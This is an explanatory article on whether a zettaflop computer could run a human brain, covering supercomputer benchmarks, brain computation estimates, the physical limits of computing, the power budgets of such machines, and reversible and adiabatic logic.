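# Zettaflop computers and whole-brain simulation: what physics, engineering and neuroscience allow

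## What a zettaflop is, and the argument that one could run a brain

A zettaflop computer performs 10^21 floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, each stored as digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23. Nobody has built a machine this fast for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, though engineers have published design studies for one since at least 2005. Neuroscientists and computer designers have also tried for decades to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. These two lines of work can be combined into an argument that a computer could simulate a human brain, because no law of physics forbids a zettaflop computer and designs for one exist.

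That argument mixes three claims: that the machine is possible, that it could run a network with as many cells and connections as a human brain, and that such a network would behave like a brain. The third claim is the boldest, and it does not follow from either of the others.

### Units, number formats and tests of speed

Engineers measure computer speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. Each prefix in the series from kilo to zetta is a thousand times the one before.

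| Unit | FLOPS | Machines that reached it | A zettaflop is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teraflop | 10^12 | ASCI Red at Sandia, 1990s | a billion times faster |
| Petaflop | 10^15 | Roadrunner at Los Alamos, 2008 | a million times faster |
| Exaflop | 10^18 | Five on the November 2026 TOP500 list | a thousand times faster |
| Zettaflop | 10^21 | None in 64-bit arithmetic | – |

A forecast of a zettaflop computer means little without a number format. Scientific simulation mostly uses FP64, or double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, with about sixteen significant decimal digits. AI programs can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits (a 4-bit format has only sixteen possible bit patterns). Multiplying these shorter numbers takes much smaller circuits and far less energy, so a chip can do many more multiplications each second, and each still counts as one floating-point operation. The Next Platform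 quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, as expecting machines close to half a zettaflop within two or three hardware generations, but he was talking about low-precision arithmetic for machine learning.

A computer's stated speed may also be either a calculated peak or a measured score. Peak speed is the number of processor cores times the ticks per second times the operations each core can do per tick. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second, and TOP500 (2026) lists its peak as 2.736 exaflops, which works out at 128 operations per core per tick. Measured speed comes from timing a program. The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993, uses High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations in FP64. Solving n equations takes about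 (2/3)n^3 operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. LineShine scored 2.198 exaflops, 80 percent of its peak.

The gap can be wider. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives its El Capitan machine a speed of 2.821 exaflops, more than LineShine's peak, but El Capitan reached only 1.809 exaflops on HPL, according to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. Measured speed also depends on the test. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports 7.92 exaflops for LineShine on HPL-MxP, a version of HPL that allows low-precision arithmetic, and 22 petaflops on HPCG, which is meant to resemble data-heavy scientific work. These two results differ by a factor of 360. Unless a source states otherwise, a supercomputer's speed usually means its HPL score.

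On that measure LineShine holds the record, and it kept first place in the 68th list, which TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November. A zettaflop is about 455 times LineShine's score and about 51 times the combined score of all 500 machines on the list, which Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts at 19.57 exaflops.

The Top500 record covers only machines whose owners submit a result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and a large American centre at the University of Illinois among those that don't submit, and most new hardware now goes into AI data centres that never appear on the list. A faster FP64 machine than LineShine may well exist, but one 455 times as fast would be hard to hide, because LineShine itself draws 42 megawatts.

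### What "a million times faster" refers to

People who make this argument sometimes add that a zettaflop computer would be a million times faster than the best supercomputers. This was true for a while after the fastest supercomputer reached a petaflop in 2008, because a zettaflop is a million petaflops. *One million trillion computations per second envisioned by Sandia and Oak Ridge* (Sandia Lab News, February 2008) reported that no machine had yet reached a petaflop, and IBM's Roadrunner did so a few months later.

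When Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, presented his zettaflop studies in 2005, he used Sandia's Red Storm as his reference machine. Its contract speed was 40 teraflops. A zettaflop was 25 million times that speed, and is 455 times today's record.

Someone who repeats the phrase today and means it literally is describing a machine with a million times LineShine's score, which is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOPS, or 2,200 zettaflops. The design work does not reach that speed. *Petaflops, Exaflops, and Zettaflops for Science and Defense* (DeBenedictis, 2005) looked at what a supercomputer costing about $100 million might one day do. It estimated that even nanotechnology combined with reversible logic, an unconventional kind of circuit that reuses most of its signal energy, would reach only "perhaps 1 Zettaflops".

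### Neurons, synapses and early estimates

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals through a tree of fine branches. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, down a single long fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience.

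A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, but the number of synapses is much less certain. Modha (2012), who led IBM's work on brain-inspired computing, cites a textbook figure of 2.4 × 10^14, while the neuroscientist Henry Markram, in insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011), spoke of a thousand trillion (10^15). Estimates usually range from 10^14 to 10^15, or about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

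People have long multiplied counts like these to estimate how much computation the brain does. Merkle (1989), in *Brain limits*, thought that neither of the standard measures of computer speed suited the brain and proposed counting synapse operations per second. Furber (2004), in *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, assumed 10^11 neurons with 10^4 inputs each, firing a few tens of times a second, and estimated that a simulation would have to process around 10^16 connections per second. If each connection takes one operation, that is ten petaflops. According to The Kurzweil Library's *‘Exaflop’ Supercomputer Planning Begins* (2008), the futurist Ray Kurzweil reached the same figure and considered it enough for a functional simulation of every region of the brain.

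This reasoning has led to several forecasts. Alfred Zollar, an IBM executive, told a trade fair that supercomputers would reach a petaflop, or a quadrillion calculations a second, by 2010 and so match the speed of the human brain (quoted in Modha 2007, *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec*). Hans Meuer, a founder of the TOP500 list, made the same argument for an exaflop in Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*. Markram also thought that about an exaflop would be enough to simulate the human brain at the level of cells, by 2023 if funding and computers kept growing as planned. In 2013 the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann expected exascale machines to make whole-brain simulation possible at the level of single nerve cells and their synapses, Gizmodo reported.

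It is unclear who first argued that a zettaflop computer could run a brain. The Sandia design studies were for other uses. DeBenedictis designed his machine around a global climate model and did not include brain simulation among its applications, so the link to the brain must have come from the separate literature on brain simulation.

LineShine is now about 2,200 times as fast as the machine Zollar had in mind, 220 times as fast as Kurzweil's estimate requires and twice as fast as Markram's requires. No one has simulated a working human brain on it. Zollar compared only speeds, though, and Markram added a long list of biology that would have to be integrated first. Either the estimates were too low, in which case a bigger machine might help, or simulating a brain requires more than speed.

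### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the zettaflop argument needs all of the following:

1. Physics permits a machine that does 10^21 FLOPS.
2. Engineers can build it at a bearable cost in power and money.
3. A computer can simulate a human brain in real time with no more than 10^21 FLOPS.
4. Speed is what is missing. Everything else a simulated brain needs is at hand, or will be by the time the machine is.

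The conclusion is that whoever builds a zettaflop computer will be able to run a human brain on it.

A zettaflop machine can be physically possible and still be impractical. In a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the estimated power of such a machine is more than ten gigawatts with the technology of the day and tens of kilowatts at the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release. Physics allows both machines, but a laboratory could power only the second. Having a design also doesn't mean that engineers can build it. DeBenedictis states in *Reversible logic for supercomputing* that a zettaflop climate machine would require departures from the mainstream in both climate software and research on reversible logic.

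Thomas Sterling, a prominent supercomputer designer, has argued that zettaflops are out of reach. Barr (2012), in *Zettaflops Will Happen Says HPC Analyst*, conceded that Sterling's case "made a lot of sense" but answered it with a list of embarrassing predictions, including that the world would need only five computers and that the iPod would be finished within a year. This is a weak answer, because those predictions were about markets and Sterling's claim was about what machines can do. It would be just as easy to list optimistic forecasts that failed, such as Markram's date of 2023.

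10^21 FLOPS may be far more than enough to simulate a brain or far too little, depending on how much of the biology the simulation includes. Furber's calculation treats a neuron as something that adds up incoming spikes. Dettmers (2015) objects that neurons learn even when they do not fire, that their proteins process information without any spike, and that they adjust the activity of their genes to suit the task. He argues that these processes raise the brain's computational complexity by orders of magnitude. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an investigation into how many FLOPS would match what the brain can do. A computer might match a person's abilities without simulating a single neuron, so a figure for that goal cannot simply be used as the figure for simulating a brain.

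The argument also assumes that a computer can calculate the brain's activity at all. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that set the terms for most later discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) derive this assumption from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute anything a physical system can. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not show that the calculation is feasible.

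If speed were the only obstacle to simulating a human brain, the work could start now, because a slower computer can run the same program over a longer time. If one second of brain time takes 10^21 operations, LineShine at its HPL speed would need 455 seconds to simulate it, about seven and a half minutes. A simulated day would take fifteen months. Even at that pace, the experiment would be important enough that nobody would wait for a zettaflop computer to begin it. Today's machines may lack the memory, or may be unable to move data between processors quickly enough, but those are limits other than arithmetic speed.

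People who work on whole-brain emulation generally consider other problems more pressing than computing speed. According to a passage from the 2008 roadmap, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*, computer hardware is likely to develop more or less as usual, but working out from a scan how each neuron and synapse functions needs a research push. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power, and describes the shortage of data as more fundamental than either.

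### Simulation and emulation

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous, because "running a brain" can mean either simulation or emulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues take from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes as the original, down to a stated level of biological detail.

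Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, which makes it a simulation. But a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

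Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O its output. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. This test is too hard to meet strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial error grows until the model diverges from the original. The paper therefore suggests a softer test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then follow a course that the real brain might have taken.

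How close a given model comes to an emulation is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales:

- the accuracy of the wiring
- the share of neurons included
- the variety of cell types
- the capacity of connections to change
- the detail within each neuron
- the chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave
- the resolution in time

They set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation, but stress that a model can reach it and still be inaccurate. They also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90 percent of the real brain's neurons.

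Neuroscientists often use "whole-brain simulation" more loosely, for any model that covers a brain neuron by neuron, whether or not its outputs resemble anything a brain does. This caused confusion in 2012, after IBM researchers simulated a network on the scale of 10^14 synapses, a number they had taken from the human brain. Modha published a clarification that the team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain, and that its "neurons" and "synapses" were mathematical abstractions chosen to suit the engineering of a new kind of computer.

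## What physics allows: heat, noise and the speed of light

Physics permits a zettaflop machine, since the quantum limits on computing speed are far above a zettaflop. Power is a harder constraint. The minimum power such a machine needs ranges from tens of kilowatts to several gigawatts, depending on how its circuits cope with noise and how much of its hardware does something other than arithmetic.

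### Quantum limits on speed

A computer works by changing from one physical state to another, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each change, which is shorter for systems with more energy. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest state needs at least h/4E to reach a fully distinct state, where h is Planck's constant. A system that passes through a long series of distinct states, as a computer does, needs at least twice that long per step. One joule therefore supports at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

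These are logic operations on single bits, and one FP64 operation takes about 20,000 of them. A zettaflop machine therefore performs about 2 × 10^25 logic operations a second, and under the quantum bound it must hold about seven billionths of a joule to do so. The machine does not use this energy up, so the figure is not a power requirement.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated that an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that devotes all its mass-energy, mc^2, to computing, could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is four times Bremermann's older limit of mc^2/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd cites critics who faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

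For a fixed amount of energy, adding processors does not raise the total number of operations per second. As *Computational capacity of the universe* explains, N gates that share the energy each run N times more slowly than one gate with all of it. Gravity may lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds stricter than Lloyd's by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial. Even the serial bound allows the logic operations of more than 10^16 zettaflop machines.

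Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach such limits. In a conventional computer, almost all the energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for logic, and each bit uses billions of electrons. But a zettaflop machine doesn't need to come near these limits.

### The Landauer limit

Heat sets a much tighter limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. DeBenedictis (2004), in *Completing the Journey of Moore's Law*, gives a version of the argument that needs only the definition of entropy and the second law of thermodynamics:

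1. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.
2. Take a memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1. If the rest of the machine has W possible arrangements, the machine with its cell has 2W, and its entropy is k ln 2W.
3. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Only W arrangements remain, so the entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
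4. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
5. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of kT ln 2. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

*Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004) reaches the same result by counting states. The laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between a 0 and a 1 cannot vanish. When a computer overwrites the bit, the difference passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

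The limit applies only to operations that lose information, so reversible logic, which loses none, avoids it. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which inputs produced it. A NOT gate only swaps 0 and 1, so its input can always be recovered. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of energy, which Lloyd describes as false. Ordinary chips do release at least that much even for NOT, because, as Frank points out, a conventional NOT gate erases its previous output by overwriting it whenever its input changes.

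The limit also doesn't cap speed, since a computer can erase as many bits a second as its power supply and cooling allow. Running the chips cold lowers kT ln 2 but saves no energy overall because, as DeBenedictis notes, the refrigerator uses the power that the chips save. At 60 kelvin, for example, the limit is a fifth of its room-temperature value, but even an ideal refrigerator needs four joules of work to pump each joule of heat out to a 300-kelvin room, which brings the total back to the room-temperature value.

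Real hardware releases far more heat than the Landauer limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) puts modern computers at a billion times the limit, or about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). That figure fits the energy used to send a bit off a chip better than the energy used to switch a gate. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from the research group Epoch AI, lists 1 to 10 picojoules for sending a bit off the chip and 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules for switching a gate. Switching a gate therefore uses 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit.

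CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors, stores a bit as charge on capacitors. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes most of the excess heat of erasure in these circuits to discharging the capacitors. Physicists have come close to the limit in laboratory erasures, but Whitelam (2026), in *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*, notes that the measuring and control equipment in such experiments uses many orders of magnitude more energy than the erasure itself. In his simulated gates, the control system emits roughly as much heat as the logic, but nobody has shown that a large computer could do the same.

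### From one bit to a zettaflop machine

Calculating a computer's power use from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit requires knowing how many bits a floating-point operation erases and how far above that minimum practical circuits must operate. DeBenedictis worked through both questions in 2005. He started from Red Storm, which drew 2 megawatts, and asked how fast any machine could run on the roughly 750 kilowatts that reached Red Storm's processor chips.

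At the Landauer limit, 750 kilowatts can power about 2 × 10^26 logic operations a second. An FP64 unit has around 100,000 gates, of which about 20,000 switch in a typical operation, so this comes to 10 zettaflops. DeBenedictis then divided by 4 to allow for noise margins, uneven components and other losses, which left 2.5 zettaflops. He said he could cite no authority for the factor of 4.

The next factor, 100, is the extra signal energy needed to keep thermal noise from corrupting the results. Random motion of electrons disturbs every signal, and the chance that it flips a bit is about e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy of the signal. If E is only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that chance is one half, so the output is random. The signal must therefore carry much more energy, and conventional circuits turn all of it into heat when they switch.

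How much more energy is needed depends on how many errors the owner can tolerate. Frank considers a chip with a billion gates that runs at 10 billion ticks a second for about three years, which amounts to about 10^27 switches. Limiting it to one expected error takes 62 kT per switch. DeBenedictis aimed for one error in 10^30 operations and used 70 kT, which is 100 times the Landauer energy. At that error rate, a zettaflop machine would have one thermal error about every 14 hours. At 40 kT it would have some 85 million a second, and at 100 kT it could expect to run for longer than the age of the universe without one. Thermal noise therefore sets a firm minimum on the switching energy of logic that cannot correct its own errors, but a modest amount of energy above that minimum makes thermal errors negligible.

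The last factor is the overhead of a programmable processor. Such a chip must fetch instructions, decode them and move data, and in 2005 it spent about 1 percent of its power on floating-point arithmetic. DeBenedictis used a ratio of 125 to 1 for this overhead, a figure he credited to the computer architect Bill Dally. After allowing for noise immunity, the overhead would reduce the computing speed that his 750 kilowatts could support from 25 exaflops to 200 petaflops.

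DeBenedictis calculated speeds for a fixed power. The table instead uses his factors to calculate the power needed for one zettaflop and for about 2,200 zettaflops, a million times LineShine's record. These power figures do not appear in his paper.

| Stage | Factor | One zettaflop | A million times LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 20,000 logic operations per FP64 operation | – | 75 kW | 165 MW |
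| With manufacturing margin | 4 | 300 kW | 660 MW |
| With immunity to thermal noise | 100 | 30 MW | 66 GW |
| With a conventional processor | 125 | 3.75 GW | 8.2 TW |

Without his rounding, the first figure would be 57 kilowatts instead of 75. All the figures cover only the power used by the logic. If a larger machine lost the same share of its power as Red Storm did to power conversion, fans and communication, the 30-megawatt machine would draw 80 megawatts in total and the 3.75-gigawatt machine 10 gigawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Ho and colleagues use for American industry, electricity would cost about $70 million a year for the first and $8.8 billion for the second.

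No law of physics rules out any row of the table, though the last row needs 50,000 times as much power as the first. Ordinary logic cannot run on as little power as the first two rows give, because those figures leave out the energy needed to make its answers reliable. The third row gives the realistic minimum power.

Frank estimated in 2004 that a zettaflop machine with irreversible logic would use at least 40 megawatts, which is close to DeBenedictis's figure. The agreement is partly luck, because Frank assumed 100,000 logic operations per floating-point operation, five times as many as DeBenedictis, and a somewhat higher signal energy, but included no manufacturing margin. Both men also used the same formula for noise, so neither figure independently confirms the other. They do show that quite different assumptions about the circuits can lead to similar results.

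Thirty or forty megawatts is not unusual for a supercomputer, since LineShine draws 42. DeBenedictis concluded that a zettaflop computer would need reversible logic because he assumed a budget of $100 million and a power limit of 750 kilowatts. He also considered major international projects costing about $10 billion, with 75 megawatts for logic. By his figures, such a project could reach 2.5 zettaflops with irreversible logic if it didn't use conventional processors.

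A machine a million times as fast as LineShine, by contrast, would need 66 gigawatts at the noise-immune stage. That is more than six times Norway's electricity consumption, which Frank gives as 10 gigawatts. With conventional processors, the machine would need 8.2 terawatts. Ordinary logic stops being practical somewhere between these two targets. One gigawatt of logic power would support about 33 zettaflops at the noise-immune stage.

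The factor of 125 is the least fundamental of the four, and there is now some evidence about its accuracy. DeBenedictis also estimated performance by applying the chip industry's planned improvements to Red Storm. For a conventional machine drawing the same power, this gave 32 petaflops, compared with the 200 petaflops he had derived from physics. He attributed the difference to uncertainty about the future. LineShine's peak speed works out at 130 petaflops per 2 megawatts, which is between the two estimates.

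Its gates still switch at energies far above the thermal limit, so some of the gain must have come from reducing overhead. Each of its cores does 128 floating-point operations per tick, which spreads the energy used to handle an instruction over many calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, used about ten times as many transistors for 16-bit arithmetic as a bare multiplier would need. If cutting the number of transistors tenfold also cut power tenfold, the 3.75 gigawatts in the table would fall to 375 megawatts.

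### Signal delay and cooling

Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock. No signal can cross a large machine in that time, so each processor has to work mostly on data stored nearby, but the processors eventually have to exchange results. DeBenedictis took the shortest possible delay for a cube-shaped computer to be the time light needs to travel between opposite corners and back. His 2005 design for a reversible machine was a cube 2.29 metres on a side. The round trip would take 26 billionths of a second, during which a zettaflop computer could do 26 trillion operations.

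Making the machine smaller would shorten the delay, but it needs enough surface to shed its heat. The 2.29-metre cube gave off 742 kilowatts into moving air, at 47 kilowatts per square metre. At that rate, a 30-megawatt cube would need sides of about 15 metres, and a 3.75-gigawatt cube about 163 metres. Water can in principle carry away more than a thousand times as much heat per square metre (62 megawatts, in DeBenedictis's slides). If cooling were the only constraint on size, water would allow sides of about 40 centimetres and 4.5 metres.

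Even in the 163-metre cube, the round trip takes only about 1.9 millionths of a second, roughly a five-hundredth as long as a nerve cell's spike. The speed of light would slow a program that had to synchronise every few operations, but it would not by itself stop a machine of that size from keeping pace with a brain.

### How far ordinary chips can still improve

The 30-megawatt figure assumes circuits that operate at the limit set by noise, and today's circuits are far from that limit. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how much closer CMOS could get. For a 4-bit operation, they added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They assumed 30 to 3,000 transistors, each using 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 7 to 240 kT. The wire energy depends on the wires' length and capacitance and on the square of the voltage.

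Each quantity had a wide range of plausible values, so they drew combinations at random and looked at the distribution of results. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for the difference in number format. They interpret this as an even chance that progress will stop before chips improve by that much. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction. They cite a recent trend in which the efficiency of graphics chips doubled every 2.7 years. If that continued, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

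Taking the middle of each range, wires use most of the energy, about four times as much as the transistors. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire barely changed between 2007 and 2022, and sending one bit across a chip takes around 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), four times the energy of a whole 16-bit operation. DeBenedictis's chain has no separate term for wires, so it may underestimate the energy they use.

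Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits. Extending that rule to 64 bits gives a ceiling of about 1.8 × 10^13 operations per joule, so an FP64 zettaflop would need at least 54 megawatts. This extension is rough because they justify the rule only for short numbers, but the result is within a factor of two of both earlier estimates, even though it includes the energy used by the wires. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, still uses their ceiling as the maximum efficiency of hardware.

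Two papers suggest that conventional chips have less room to improve. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the usual estimate of the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation, or 100 megawatts for a zettaflop. That is only about twice the energy implied by Ho and colleagues' ceiling for 64-bit arithmetic, but about thirty times as much for 16-bit arithmetic. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) treats 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation as a target for devices beyond digital CMOS. It describes this as 100 to 10,000 times less energy than today's systems use, which implies that they use about 10 picojoules per operation, or 10 gigawatts per zettaflop.

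Much of this disagreement is about voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy by a factor of 49. *Predictive first-principles simulations* holds that voltages have effectively stopped falling, while Ho and colleagues allowed for anything between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but they dismissed this as unrealistic for a working chip, partly because correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. They also cited research that puts the most efficient voltage at around 0.2 volts, because below that the current leaking through idle transistors wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

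In *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026) at MIT simulated two kinds of adder and two kinds of multiplier at about 0.08 to 0.13 volts. At such low voltages, small differences between transistors make many gates fail to restore a weakened signal to a clean 0 or 1. The team found that a faulty gate weakens the signal only slightly, and that a healthy gate further along can restore it. This challenges a long-standing objection to very low voltages, which rested on engineers' assumption that a single faulty gate would ruin the whole circuit.

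A circuit gives a wrong answer only when a cluster of neighbouring gates fails together. McCourt and colleagues fitted the probability that a circuit of N gates fails as about ½N × p^k, where p is the probability that one gate fails and k is the number of gates in the cluster. At the lowest voltage they tested, k was about 8. If one gate in a hundred failed, a circuit of 10,000 gates would then have about 1 chance in 2 trillion of failing.

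They estimate that chips built this way could cut the energy of running AI models by a factor of 10 to 100. This would not exceed Ho and colleagues' ceiling, which already allows for 0.1 volts, but it makes the optimistic end of their voltage range more plausible. The simulations cover only faults caused by variation between transistors, not leakage, timing errors or thermal noise. The team proposes to deal with those by keeping every transistor busy and adding error-correcting codes, one of which stores a 12-bit number in 19 bits. These remedies suit chips that do the repetitive matrix arithmetic of AI much better than general-purpose processors, and nobody has yet built a complete chip to test them.

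All of these CMOS estimates assume that a circuit throws away its signal energy every time it switches. Ho and colleagues call this the most important assumption behind their ceiling, and they excluded energy-recovering circuits from their study.

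## Reversible and superconducting logic

Circuits that recover their signal energy could in principle run a zettaflop machine on much less than the 30 megawatts that ordinary logic needs at the noise limit. They have to compute without erasing bits and move charge slowly enough that little energy turns into heat. To fit DeBenedictis's budget of 750 kilowatts, they would have to cut the power by a factor of 40. A chip that the London company Vaire Computing tested in 2025 saved about 30 percent. Superconducting circuits use far less energy per switch, but they have to be kept very cold, and refrigeration uses most of the energy they save.

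### Computing without erasing bits

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing its inputs. It has three inputs, A, B and C, and three outputs. A and B pass through unchanged, and C flips only if A and B are both 1.

| Inputs A, B, C | Outputs A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
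| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight output patterns differ, so the outputs determine the inputs, and running the gate a second time restores them. The third output is A AND B if C starts at 0, and the opposite, NAND, if C starts at 1. NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. So are Fredkin gates, which swap two of their bits when the third is 1.

Reversible gates, however, leave behind unwanted bits. Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step but, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts, he gave up on it because the records would soon fill its memory. A zettaflop machine that kept one extra bit per floating-point operation would fill 125 exabytes of memory every second.

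Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way out in 1973:

1. Run the program with reversible gates and keep all the intermediate results.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This erases nothing.
3. Run the program backwards, which returns all the intermediate results to zero.

Only the input and the answer remain, and the working memory is free for the next job. The method takes about twice as long as running the program once, but midway through, the computer still has to hold the whole record.

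A later version, which Bennett published in 1989 and Frank illustrates in his slides, needs much less memory but more time. The computer splits the program into segments and stores a checkpoint, a copy of the state of the calculation, after each one. When it no longer needs a checkpoint, it clears it by running the segment backwards. Grouping the segments in n levels, with k blocks at each level, covers k^n segments. The computer has to run (2k − 1)^n segments, forwards or backwards, but never holds more than n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints besides the input. For a program of a million segments, the trade looks like this:

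| Blocks per level (k) | Levels (n) | Running time, compared with one ordinary run | Checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 times | 1,999 |
| 100 | 3 | 8 times | 298 |
| 10 | 6 | 47 times | 55 |

The extra runs use energy as well as time. If reversible circuits used a fiftieth of the usual energy per operation, a machine working as in the last row would lose nearly all of that saving, because it would do 47 times as many operations. A designer can also let the machine erase some bits, which releases heat but often uses less energy than undoing everything.

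### Charging a capacitor slowly

Reversible gates save almost no energy if the transistors inside them switch in the ordinary way. A wire or transistor gate acts as a capacitor, and a conventional chip charges it by connecting it suddenly to a supply at constant voltage V. The supply delivers energy CV^2, where C is the capacitance. The capacitor stores half of this energy, and the other half becomes heat in the resistance of the path. Lowering the resistance doesn't reduce this loss, because the current rises as the resistance falls. When the chip discharges the capacitor to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

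Adiabatic switching replaces the sudden connection with a supply voltage that rises gradually over a time t. The capacitor's voltage follows closely behind, so there is never much voltage across the resistance R. The current is CV/t, and the heat it produces is:

I^2Rt = (CV/t)^2 × Rt = (RC/t)CV^2

Charging a capacitor by raising the voltage slowly over a time t loses less energy than the conventional ½CV^2, by a factor of t/2RC. Lowering the voltage just as slowly returns the stored energy to the supply. This factor applies when t is much longer than RC, the characteristic time for a capacitor to charge through its resistance.

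A capacitance of 1 femtofarad charged through a resistance of 10,000 ohms has an RC time constant of 10 picoseconds. Charging it suddenly from a 0.8-volt supply wastes 320 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). Charging it over a nanosecond, 100 times RC, wastes 6.4 attojoules, a fiftieth as much.

The circuit would have to run infinitely slowly to lose no heat, according to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*. A circuit that switches ten times more slowly wastes a tenth of the energy on each operation, but the machine needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work. Halving the power therefore means doubling the number of chips, before counting the extra transistors in each reversible gate. Frank put that overhead at a factor of two or more.

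### Leakage, power supplies and leftover erasures

Slowing down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current even when they are off, and longer operations give them more time to leak. The table continues the example, assuming that each circuit leaks one nanowatt. One clock cycle takes four ramp times, one each for the voltage to rise, hold, fall and wait. A conventional circuit would lose 640 attojoules charging and discharging once.

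| Ramp time | Clock speed | Circuits needed for the same work | Lost in resistance | Lost to leakage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 2.5 GHz | 1 | 128 aJ | 0.4 aJ | 5 times |
| 1 ns | 250 MHz | 10 | 12.8 aJ | 4 aJ | 38 times |
| 10 ns | 25 MHz | 100 | 1.3 aJ | 40 aJ | 15 times |
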